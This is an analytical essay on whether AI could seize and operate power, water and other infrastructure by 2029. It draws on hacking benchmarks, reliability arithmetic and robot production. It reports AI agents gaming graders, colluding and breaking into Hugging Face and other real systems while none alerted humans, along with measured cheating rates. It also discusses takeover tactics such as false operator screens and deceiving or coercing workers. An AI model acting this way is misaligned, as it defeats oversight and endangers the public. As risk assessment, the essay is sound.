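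An attacker who gets into a controller may still be unable to make the plant do what they want. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both access and control by connecting agents to four real controllers that ran simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping tanks at the right level. To succeed, an agent had to hold the process in a harmful state for 30 seconds. Across five models, agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 15.

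In 98 of the runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, it changed a setting that mattered to the process but could not produce or sustain the harmful state, because the controllers kept acting to correct the process. After making such a change, agents that could see more of what was happening in the plant succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 44% for those with less information.

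These results probably understate what the newest models can do, since GPT-5.5 is older than both Astra models. But the agents started with a connection to the controller, no operator was ready to intervene, and causing harm for 30 seconds falls far short of running a plant for a day.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested a larger part of the route on a mock factory with hundreds of devices. AI models met all eight of its objectives, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. It had to wait for human approval before doing anything physical. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster. One recognised that it could send real commands while the operators'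 screens showed false readings. This ability matters more for seizing infrastructure than for disrupting it, because operators who think all is well have no reason to switch to manual control.

Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results. Other industrial tests have been less impressive. When the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an existing attack to a different controller, it succeeded only with a lot of expert help, and an attempt to go further left the controller unusable (TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*). Another company, Frenos, found that the best models wrote workable plans for attacking water and power systems about 90% of the time, but some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have (Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*).

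Attackers' lack of engineering knowledge has protected industrial plants about as much as passwords have. The security company Kaspersky counted roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of these, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants self-destructed before it could attack them, because of an error in how it checked its target. Its makers also hadn't finished the part that would do the damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes both cases. A superintelligence would know more refrigeration engineering than any intruder so far, but it would still have to learn the layout and quirks of each plant.

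### What people have done with AI

Attackers already use AI against infrastructure companies. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility that serves Monterrey. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's pumps and valves as a valuable target without being told to look for one. The attacker tried and failed to break into that system, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the intrusion had reached the utility's operational systems (WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*).

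Such attacks became much more common in the autumn. On 13 November the FBI warned about Artex, a free program that uses AI agents to carry out many stages of a break-in. Attackers had used it against energy, telecommunications and financial companies, among others, and in some cases gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned publicly that hackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement (Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

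In late November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). But it said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This fits the FBI's account, since an attacker who can try thousands of companies cheaply doesn't need new methods to find a few with weak defences.

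In the six months to October this year, attackers also disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI, so they show that the facilities are vulnerable but aren't evidence of what AI can do.

In the Mexican and Artex attacks, people chose the targets and used AI to attack them. Such attacks are evidence of what AI can do, but not of its motives. Models have also broken out of test environments and entered outside systems unprompted, and AISI found that models took unrequested actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests.

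### A weakness that many systems share

Breaking into utilities one at a time is slow, so a flaw in something they all rely on could be much more useful to an attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding the methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

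Utilities use cryptography to protect remote logins and to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. If an AI system could forge a manufacturer's digital signature, it could in principle send a fake update to all of that manufacturer's customers. Nothing in the statement shows that these weaknesses would allow this, and the Financial Times reported that they don't break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. The statement still matters because it shows that AI can find flaws in mathematics that experts had trusted.

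Replacing the cryptography will be easier for some organisations than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch in the first half of 2027, but a utility may have to replace old controllers that can't run the new software. Many of these controllers accept commands with no cryptographic check, so an intruder who can reach them doesn't need to break any cryptography.

### Whether defenders can keep up

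Defenders can use the same models. When AISI used them to test its own systems, one model found a serious flaw for under £150 in computing costs. The flaw would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps, and a routine review would probably have missed it. A company can also give an AI defender its source code and network diagrams, which an attacker has to steal or guess.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it. The NCSC now advises companies to patch within hours, not days. A cloud company might manage that, but a power station often has to wait for a planned shutdown before it can update a turbine's controls, and the maker of an old controller may have stopped issuing updates. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC predicted that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't.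 Industrial equipment with weak security is likely to be in the second group.

Defenders have little time before models that anyone can download catch up with the best ones at hacking. Haigh said the downloadable models are four to six months behind, so he expects them to match Astra during 2027. Once someone has downloaded such a model, its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

A utility that can't patch a controller can still disconnect it from the internet, limit who may send it commands, and fit safety devices that don't depend on software. These measures are old and fairly cheap, and they work even against a very good hacker because they remove the route in. But utilities opened those routes for remote work, which becomes harder without them. PLCBench also found that the automatic protections in its simulated plants did not cover every harmful state.

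### Disruption

AI could very probably disrupt some infrastructure before the end of 2029. Hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 without AI, and many small utilities have poor defences. In tests, AI agents have completed both the office-network and industrial-control stages of an attack. The main gap in the evidence is that no known AI-led attack has stopped a real power station or waterworks.

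Causing a weeks-long national blackout would be much harder. Attackers would have to hit many operators at once or destroy equipment that takes months to replace. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity, according to Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska. US agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to cause disruption in a crisis. If people can get into many operators' networks and keep that access for years, a superintelligence probably could too, and it would probably need much less time to prepare.

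### Seizing many operators at once

To seize infrastructure on a large scale, an AI would have to succeed at many companies at once. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 50 operators, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of taking all 50 would be about 0.5% (0.9^50). It might not need all of them, and a shared supplier could make the outcomes far from independent. The FBI described a compromise of one backup service that led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 of the service's customers. But once the first few operators lost control, the rest would have a reason to disconnect.

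An AI system's chances of taking control also depend on the kind of infrastructure. In finance, communications and data centres, whoever has administrative control of the software controls most of the operation, so the Zero Energy result is quite direct evidence. It seems plausible that a superintelligence could seize large parts of these sectors, though their owners could still cut the power to the machines. People can work the breakers and valves of a power grid or waterworks by hand, and the Ukrainian crews ended the hackers' control within hours. To keep control of such systems, an AI system would have to deceive the staff, win them over or physically keep them out, and no hacking test measures whether it could.

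Nobody has yet shown AI seizing even one defended utility and keeping it for a day. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges and to start future versions of Zero Energy from outside the network as well as inside. An industrial range where engineers could disconnect the controllers and run the plant by hand would test seizure much better than any range so far.

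## Whether AI could keep infrastructure running

How long an AI system could keep control of a power company it had seized depends largely on whether it could keep the company running. This sustained operation is the most demanding of the three grades of control, and it takes a great deal of routine work unrelated to hacking.

### What the work consists of

| Work | Power grid | Water system | Chip plant |
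|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Frequency, voltage, loads on lines | Pressure, chlorine levels | Temperature, vibration, defects |
| Decisions | Which generators run, which lines can close for maintenance | Pump schedules, chemical doses | Which batches go to which machines |
| Repair | Fallen lines, failed breakers | Burst mains, worn pumps | Machines that print and etch circuits |
| Supplies | Gas, coal, uranium | Chlorine, electricity | Pure water, gases, silicon wafers |
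| Spare parts | Transformers, switchgear | Valves, motors | Lenses, lasers, vacuum pumps |
| Staff | Control-room operators, line crews | Plant operators, pipe crews | Technicians, suppliers' engineers |

Neglecting this work causes harm at very different speeds. A grid can collapse within seconds. A waterworks that ran out of chlorine could keep delivering water, but the water would soon be unsafe to drink. A chip plant could close for a year without causing power cuts, though an AI would eventually need one to replace its worn-out processors.

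Software could do most of the monitoring and deciding needed to keep infrastructure running, but the rest of the work is physical, and there is a lot of it. The grid has about 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, according to Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years. At that rate, one ordered in mid-2027 would arrive around the end of 2029.

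### The reliability gap

A 50% success rate is useful to a hacker who can keep trying, but a control room needs far better. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. Its time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the longest task it can do with success rate p is

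T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of steps in which any failure causes the whole task to fail, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

By this formula, the 16-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview shrinks to about 14 minutes at 99% reliability and about 8 seconds at 99.99%. These figures are probably too high. For an early version of Mythos, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates as 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, whereas the formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts 5.6 hours at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts 3.9 hours at 80%, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes. All six models that Metavert lists fall short of the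 formula's predictions, though the error bars are wide.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that an analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that agents' failure rates seem to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. For AI agents k is about 0.6, and the ratio of logarithms in the formula is raised to the power 1/k. The table compares both versions with METR's type of curve, using a slope that matches the Mythos estimates.

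| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.99% | 8 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The bottom rows of the table are extrapolations far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that Hamilton's curve can give values a twentieth of those from METR's type of curve, an even wider gap than the table shows.

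It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't show this. If some tasks are harder than others, the failures come mostly from the hard ones, and the average failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. If failure rates do fall, an AI that had run a grid well for a week would be less likely to fail the next week, but otherwise its good week might only mean that nothing difficult had happened.

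A control room has about 1,100 eight-hour shifts a year. An operator who failed badly on 1% of them would cause about eleven serious failures a year, while one who succeeded on 99.99% would have about a 10% chance of causing any. Applying the constant-rate formula to the 40-hour horizon METR reported in November gives a current 99.99% horizon of about 21 seconds. At the current pace of one doubling every 110 days, that horizon would reach eight hours in January 2030, or in the summer of 2032 if k is 0.6. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, but it can't check this.

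In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and Ord gives their k as 0.37. The same arithmetic puts their 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second, yet people run power grids. The formula probably breaks down at such extremes, and most of a grid's reliability probably comes from procedures, alarms and protective equipment that stop one person's mistake from causing a blackout. The table is therefore a good argument against leaving an agent alone with a grid, but a weaker one if the AI built the same kind of protection around itself.

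### Checking, spare copies and retries

Dividing work into short pieces and checking each one can make an AI agent much more reliable. An eight-hour shift contains 96 five-minute pieces. If the agent gets each piece right 99% of the time and nobody checks, it has a 38% chance of finishing the shift with no uncorrected errors. If a checker catches 99% of the errors in time to fix them, the chance rises to 99%. At three shifts a day, that still leaves about eleven shifts a year with an uncorrected error, so a grid would need a better agent, a better checker or several layers of checks.

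Power engineers already have good ways to check some decisions. Before taking a line out of service for maintenance, they can simulate how the grid would respond if another line failed. An AI agent could run the same simulation on its own plan, a little like using a proof checker in mathematics. But a simulation can't show whether a crew really tightened a bolt, or whether a gas supplier will honour a contract next month.

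Retries also depend on a good checker. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed more than 99.99% of the time. Real failures are much less independent. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited retries would have left those tasks undone.

Spare copies have the same weakness. If three agents were each right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong in only about 0.03% of cases, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An AI system could use several different models, but it would then have to rely on models that might not share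 its goals.

This clustering makes agents more useful for routine work. An agent that does a job correctly today will probably do it correctly tomorrow, so an operator could find out which jobs it does reliably and give it only those. Another analysis Zhao cites found that the horizon for succeeding in four out of four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than for succeeding in a single attempt, whereas it would be four times shorter if failures were spread evenly.

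Some agents also claim to have finished tasks when they haven't. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR couldn't reliably estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Such cheating would be more dangerous in infrastructure than in programming, since a faked chlorine reading could poison a town. An AI in charge of many agents would also face the problem of those agents faking their results.

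Checks and retries also take time. Clark's *Import AI 480* describes Realtime-Bench, a benchmark of 50 games and web tasks in which the situation changes while the model is thinking. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 36%. With the clock paused, models that reason at length scored close to 70% or even 80%. A grid can avoid much of this problem because ordinary automatic controllers make the second-by-second adjustments, and an AI could leave them in place. The AI would have to act quickly mainly in emergencies, when mistakes also do the most damage.

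### Where AI already has authority

California's grid operator, CAISO, uses AI agents in its control centre. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission lines. Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night the agents analyse over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, compare them with past cases and flag anomalies. Other agents monitor critical outages and answer questions about procedures. Khuhro works for OATI, which supplies the system, so this account is likely to be favourable.

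Human reviewers at CAISO still make the final decisions, and they see the evidence behind each recommendation. According to CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, staff also cross-check requests against other records and run simulations, because a wrong entry can cause problems in real time. At the panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said common failures of language models in this kind of work include inventing data categories, ignoring instructions and writing queries in the wrong language. The laboratory was still testing AI tools for grid operators in July 2026, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

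China may have gone further. In July 2026, a company on the Yalong River in Sichuan began using an AI platform at a 10-gigawatt complex of hydroelectric, wind and solar plants. The platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and electricity trading, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Forecasting how much water will reach the dams and planning around it used to take one or two hours and now takes about ten minutes. Xinhua is a state news agency promoting a national policy, and it reports no failures. It gives detailed results only for forecasting and planning, which don't show how often the AI's dispatch decisions take effect without human approval.

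AI directly controls cooling equipment in data centres. Phaidra (2026) sells an agent that monitors the power drawn by racks of chips and adjusts the cooling equipment before the coolant warms up. An ordinary controller responds only after the temperature changes, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra says its agent responds in under ten seconds and reduces temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%. These are the company's own results, and its announcement describes no failures. The cloud company CoreWeave is installing the agent throughout its liquid-cooled data centres, where people still maintain the pumps, pipes and chips. The agent has one narrow job with a clear measure of success, so it is weak evidence that AI could manage a whole data centre.

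Waymo's driverless taxis steer, brake and choose routes themselves, while remote staff answer questions when a car is unsure and other people clean, charge and repair the fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but also sent a surge of requests for confirmation. The remote staff couldn't keep up, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited. A fleet of AI agents running a power grid could have the same problem if a storm made many of them need help at once.

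Running a small business tests a wider range of skills. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and the model made several mistakes. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

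Newer models mostly made a profit running a shop in a second trial later that year, partly because Anthropic made them follow procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. They still nearly signed a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law, until a staff member objected. The models in both trials are now old. The improvement between the trials supports the view that better procedures, as well as better models, can make AI more reliable. However, a week of poor performance would do much more harm at a waterworks than at a shop.

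These deployments have given AI direct control mainly where the job is narrow or people can step in quickly. That partly reflects caution, so utilities might be holding back systems that could already do more. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, 96% considered AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages, according to POWER. Utilities also have a practical reason to wait. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

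### Robots

An AI running infrastructure without people would need machines to do the physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Of these, 542,000 were installed that year, more than half of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms that are fixed to a factory floor and repeat the same movements, and they couldn't climb a utility pole. Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

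Robots' hands are still a serious weakness. Clark describes Tactus, a sensor glove Meta designed to record people's movements and fingertip pressure as they handle objects, because cameras can't see fingers hidden behind what they are holding. Companies need such gloves because robots still lack enough data on touch. Erdil forecasts that robots will fold laundry at human speed in 2027, which would be real progress, but replacing a damaged insulator at the top of a tower in the wind, as a line worker must, is much harder.

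The number of robots may matter less than their skill. The United States has roughly 125,000 power-line workers, so a few hundred thousand highly skilled robots could replace them all, and factories already make more robots than that every year. But the robots would also need spare parts, vehicles and chargers, which depend on mines, steelworks and chip plants that have their own workers.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate how quickly AI could expand physical production. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, and think output could grow tenfold within a few years during this stage. Later, they expect robots to build more robots and the factories to make them. They estimate that with today's physical technology and fully automated mental work, the number of robots could double about once a year.

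If annual production were 600,000 robots in 2026 and doubled every year, factories would make 8.4 million from 2027 to 2029. With those already in use, the world would have about 14 million, or about one for every 250 human workers. This total is optimistic because Forethought's estimate assumes that AI already does all the mental work. If such AI arrived at the start of 2028, production could double only twice before the deadline.

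Wartime production shows that governments can speed up manufacturing for a while. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled three times in the first two years and once in the next two. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be about 22 times the 2024 rate, which means four and a half doublings in a year or so. The American government also had willing workers, public support and designs for aircraft that already flew, whereas a robot that can repair a substation has yet to be developed.

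Materials, buildings and permits would slow growth further. Robots need motors, gears, batteries and magnets, and opening a mine takes longer than converting a car plant. A government could suspend permits, as in *AI 2027*, but concrete would still need time to set and new machines would still need testing. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) asks whether AI in a data centre could make robots as quickly as it updates its own software. It almost certainly couldn't, though better software can make existing robots more useful overnight.

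Chip production would be the last part of the economy to run without people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each contains more than 100,000 parts. A 2016 NASA paper that Clark discusses describes how robots could build a self-supporting industry on the Moon. The plan takes a few decades. It starts with crude metals and gases and brings in electronics from Earth until the sixth generation of machines. Robots on Earth might need much less time because they would start with working factories, but electronics would be hard for the same reasons.

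### Keeping the human workers

Carlsmith points out that an AI could use human labour instead of robots, and power stations already have crews who know the equipment. The AI would need to replace only the people who give the orders, whose work is largely reading screens, talking and making decisions.

The simplest way for an AI to get human help is to pay for it. Clark imagines a rogue AI, running on stolen computers, that pays people to wear gloves like Meta's. It could guide their hands while they worked and use the recordings to train robots. An AI with access to a utility's payroll would have an even easier start, since the staff already work for pay.

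Workers might also not know who was giving the orders, since a line crew usually gets its instructions from a dispatch system. False readings on the operators' screens, a trick that a model spotted in Booz Allen's mock factory, could help hide the takeover. The deception would be hard to keep up, because a power company also deals with suppliers, inspectors, banks and neighbouring grids. The AI would have to imitate the right people consistently for months, and someone could notice during any phone call.

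There is a recent precedent for coercing workers to run infrastructure. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, and Ukrainian staff went on working there under occupation. Even staff who opposed the occupiers had a reason to keep the reactors safe, since a nuclear accident would have hurt their own families. But fighting repeatedly cut the station's power lines, and by mid-September all six reactors had stopped supplying the grid. Armed control of the staff wasn't enough to keep the electricity flowing. To coerce workers itself, an AI would need people or machines to guard them at thousands of sites, or a threat serious enough to work from a distance.

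Persuasion might work better than force. Some workers could believe that the AI's orders came from a legitimate government or, perhaps rightly, that keeping hospitals supplied mattered more than who was in charge. Even people who wanted to resist would have good reason to keep working, because a strike that shut down the AI's data centres could also leave a city without heat.

An AI that relied on human workers would not have to wait for robots, but the workers could end its control if enough of them agreed to stop working. While they could still do that, the takeover would be incomplete by the definition used here. The AI would have to keep them divided, deceived or afraid until it could replace them. The Forethought stages suggest how the two routes could be combined, with people building the robots that later replace them.

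### When owners hand over control

Owners could also give AI control willingly, so it would not need to break in, deceive or coerce anyone. Utilities have sensible reasons to do this. Hamann says that operators examine only a few of the billions of possible futures for a grid, and that AI can finish some connection studies in minutes instead of months. A company that relies on such a tool may cut the staff who used to do the work, which would make the handover hard to reverse.

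New York regulators are worried about utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). On 17 September the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI systems twice a year. The utilities use AI mostly for inspections, modelling outages and customer service, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general said in October that the state's utilities use AI but that the extent isn't public. Utilities could therefore hand over much of their work to AI before outsiders knew about it, though the uses reported so far fall far short of controlling the grid.

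One utility's adoption of AI could also put pressure on the others. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers increased the number of grid operators using AI. The whole grid's performance began to slip because operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves of those with it. Those operators might decide they need AI too, but they might also demand limits on it, since the same simulations give regulators a reason to slow down. RAND adds that AI could behave erratically in a natural disaster or another emergency that is rare in its training data.

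If operators hand over control voluntarily, reliability is easier to maintain at first, because people can still catch mistakes while the AI learns the job. But a voluntary handover takes longer than a break-in. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, most utilities won't have given up control by the end of 2029. Data centres are the most likely exception. AI already runs some of their cooling, their owners adopt new technology quickly, and an AI would need data centres more than any other infrastructure.

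An AI could survive without keeping a whole country's infrastructure running. It could run a few data centres on their own gas turbines and let the rest of the grid fail. It would then need hundreds or thousands of workers instead of millions, along with a secure gas supply and enough spare chips to last until it could get more. Relying on so few sites would also make it easier for an army to surround them.

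If takeover requires infrastructure that runs without human labour, it will very probably not happen by the end of 2029, even if superintelligence arrives in 2028. Two years is too short to develop the robots, build them in large numbers and replace the supply chains behind them. If people keep doing the physical work, takeover does not have to wait for robots, and its timing depends on how soon an AI could direct those people and how long they would cooperate. I therefore consider the shortage of robots strong evidence against an AI running infrastructure without people by 2029, but only moderate evidence against an AI controlling infrastructure that people still operate.

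## Whether AI systems would try, and whether people could stop them

Nobody has yet caught an AI system trying to take over a power grid, so the evidence on motive, the fourth link, is indirect. The closest cases are several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents attacked real companies without being told to. Investigators have read the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which gives some idea of what the agents were trying to do.

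### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using only the flaw named in its task. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. About 95% of the agents that later took part in a break-in ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

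OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message in the store asking for help, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed on rules for vetoing risky steps, and some later signed their messages cryptographically so that no agent could pose as another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

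On 10 July an agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the internet. The next day the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in.

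### What the agents were after

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had read about the test online and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating. So they set out to fool the grader, and hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

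OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks most of them were more focused on the grader. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the grader as a reason and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, though an AI model did the counting and METR had little time to check it. The agents' aims matter because an agent looking only for an answer can stop once it has one, while an agent trying to control its own grading has a reason to seek more access, which is how Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would begin.

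The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the plan manipulative. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

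Many agents also helped the group even when it hurt their own results. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the others could learn how the grader worked. METR noticed no agents free-riding. A takeover by a swarm requires the copies to work together and not report one another, and these agents did both although OpenAI had not instructed them to.

The agents made much less effort to deceive people. Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but all the falsified entries METR found were small tests of ways to fool the grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. The agent that had handed out so many assignments seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when a search found no connection to the test, which suggests that it sought access only as a way to pass.

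These findings come with large caveats. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope. That question is the most important one for assessing the risk of a takeover.

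### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It found a fourth in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude to find a flag on a fictional network and said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access.

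Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

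In July Anthropic said that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

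Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is only partly reassuring, because when questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic has given METR access to investigate all four cases independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate, fifth case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

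### How often models cheat

These incidents are extreme examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Milder examples are common. AISI ran each of several models 475 times on hacking tests and counted any action outside the task's scope or against the rules as cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, most models did not admit doing anything wrong. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating.

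OpenAI's newer models did not clearly cheat less in these tests. GPT-5.5 cheated less often than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.5. With 475 runs per model, differences of one to three percentage points could be due to chance.

Even a much lower rate would produce some cheating in a large group. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of cheating, about 12 would be expected to cheat. How much that matters depends on what the other agents do when they see the cheating.

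*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents cheat and whether cheating spreads among them, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty, so a program written honestly would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone did so. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

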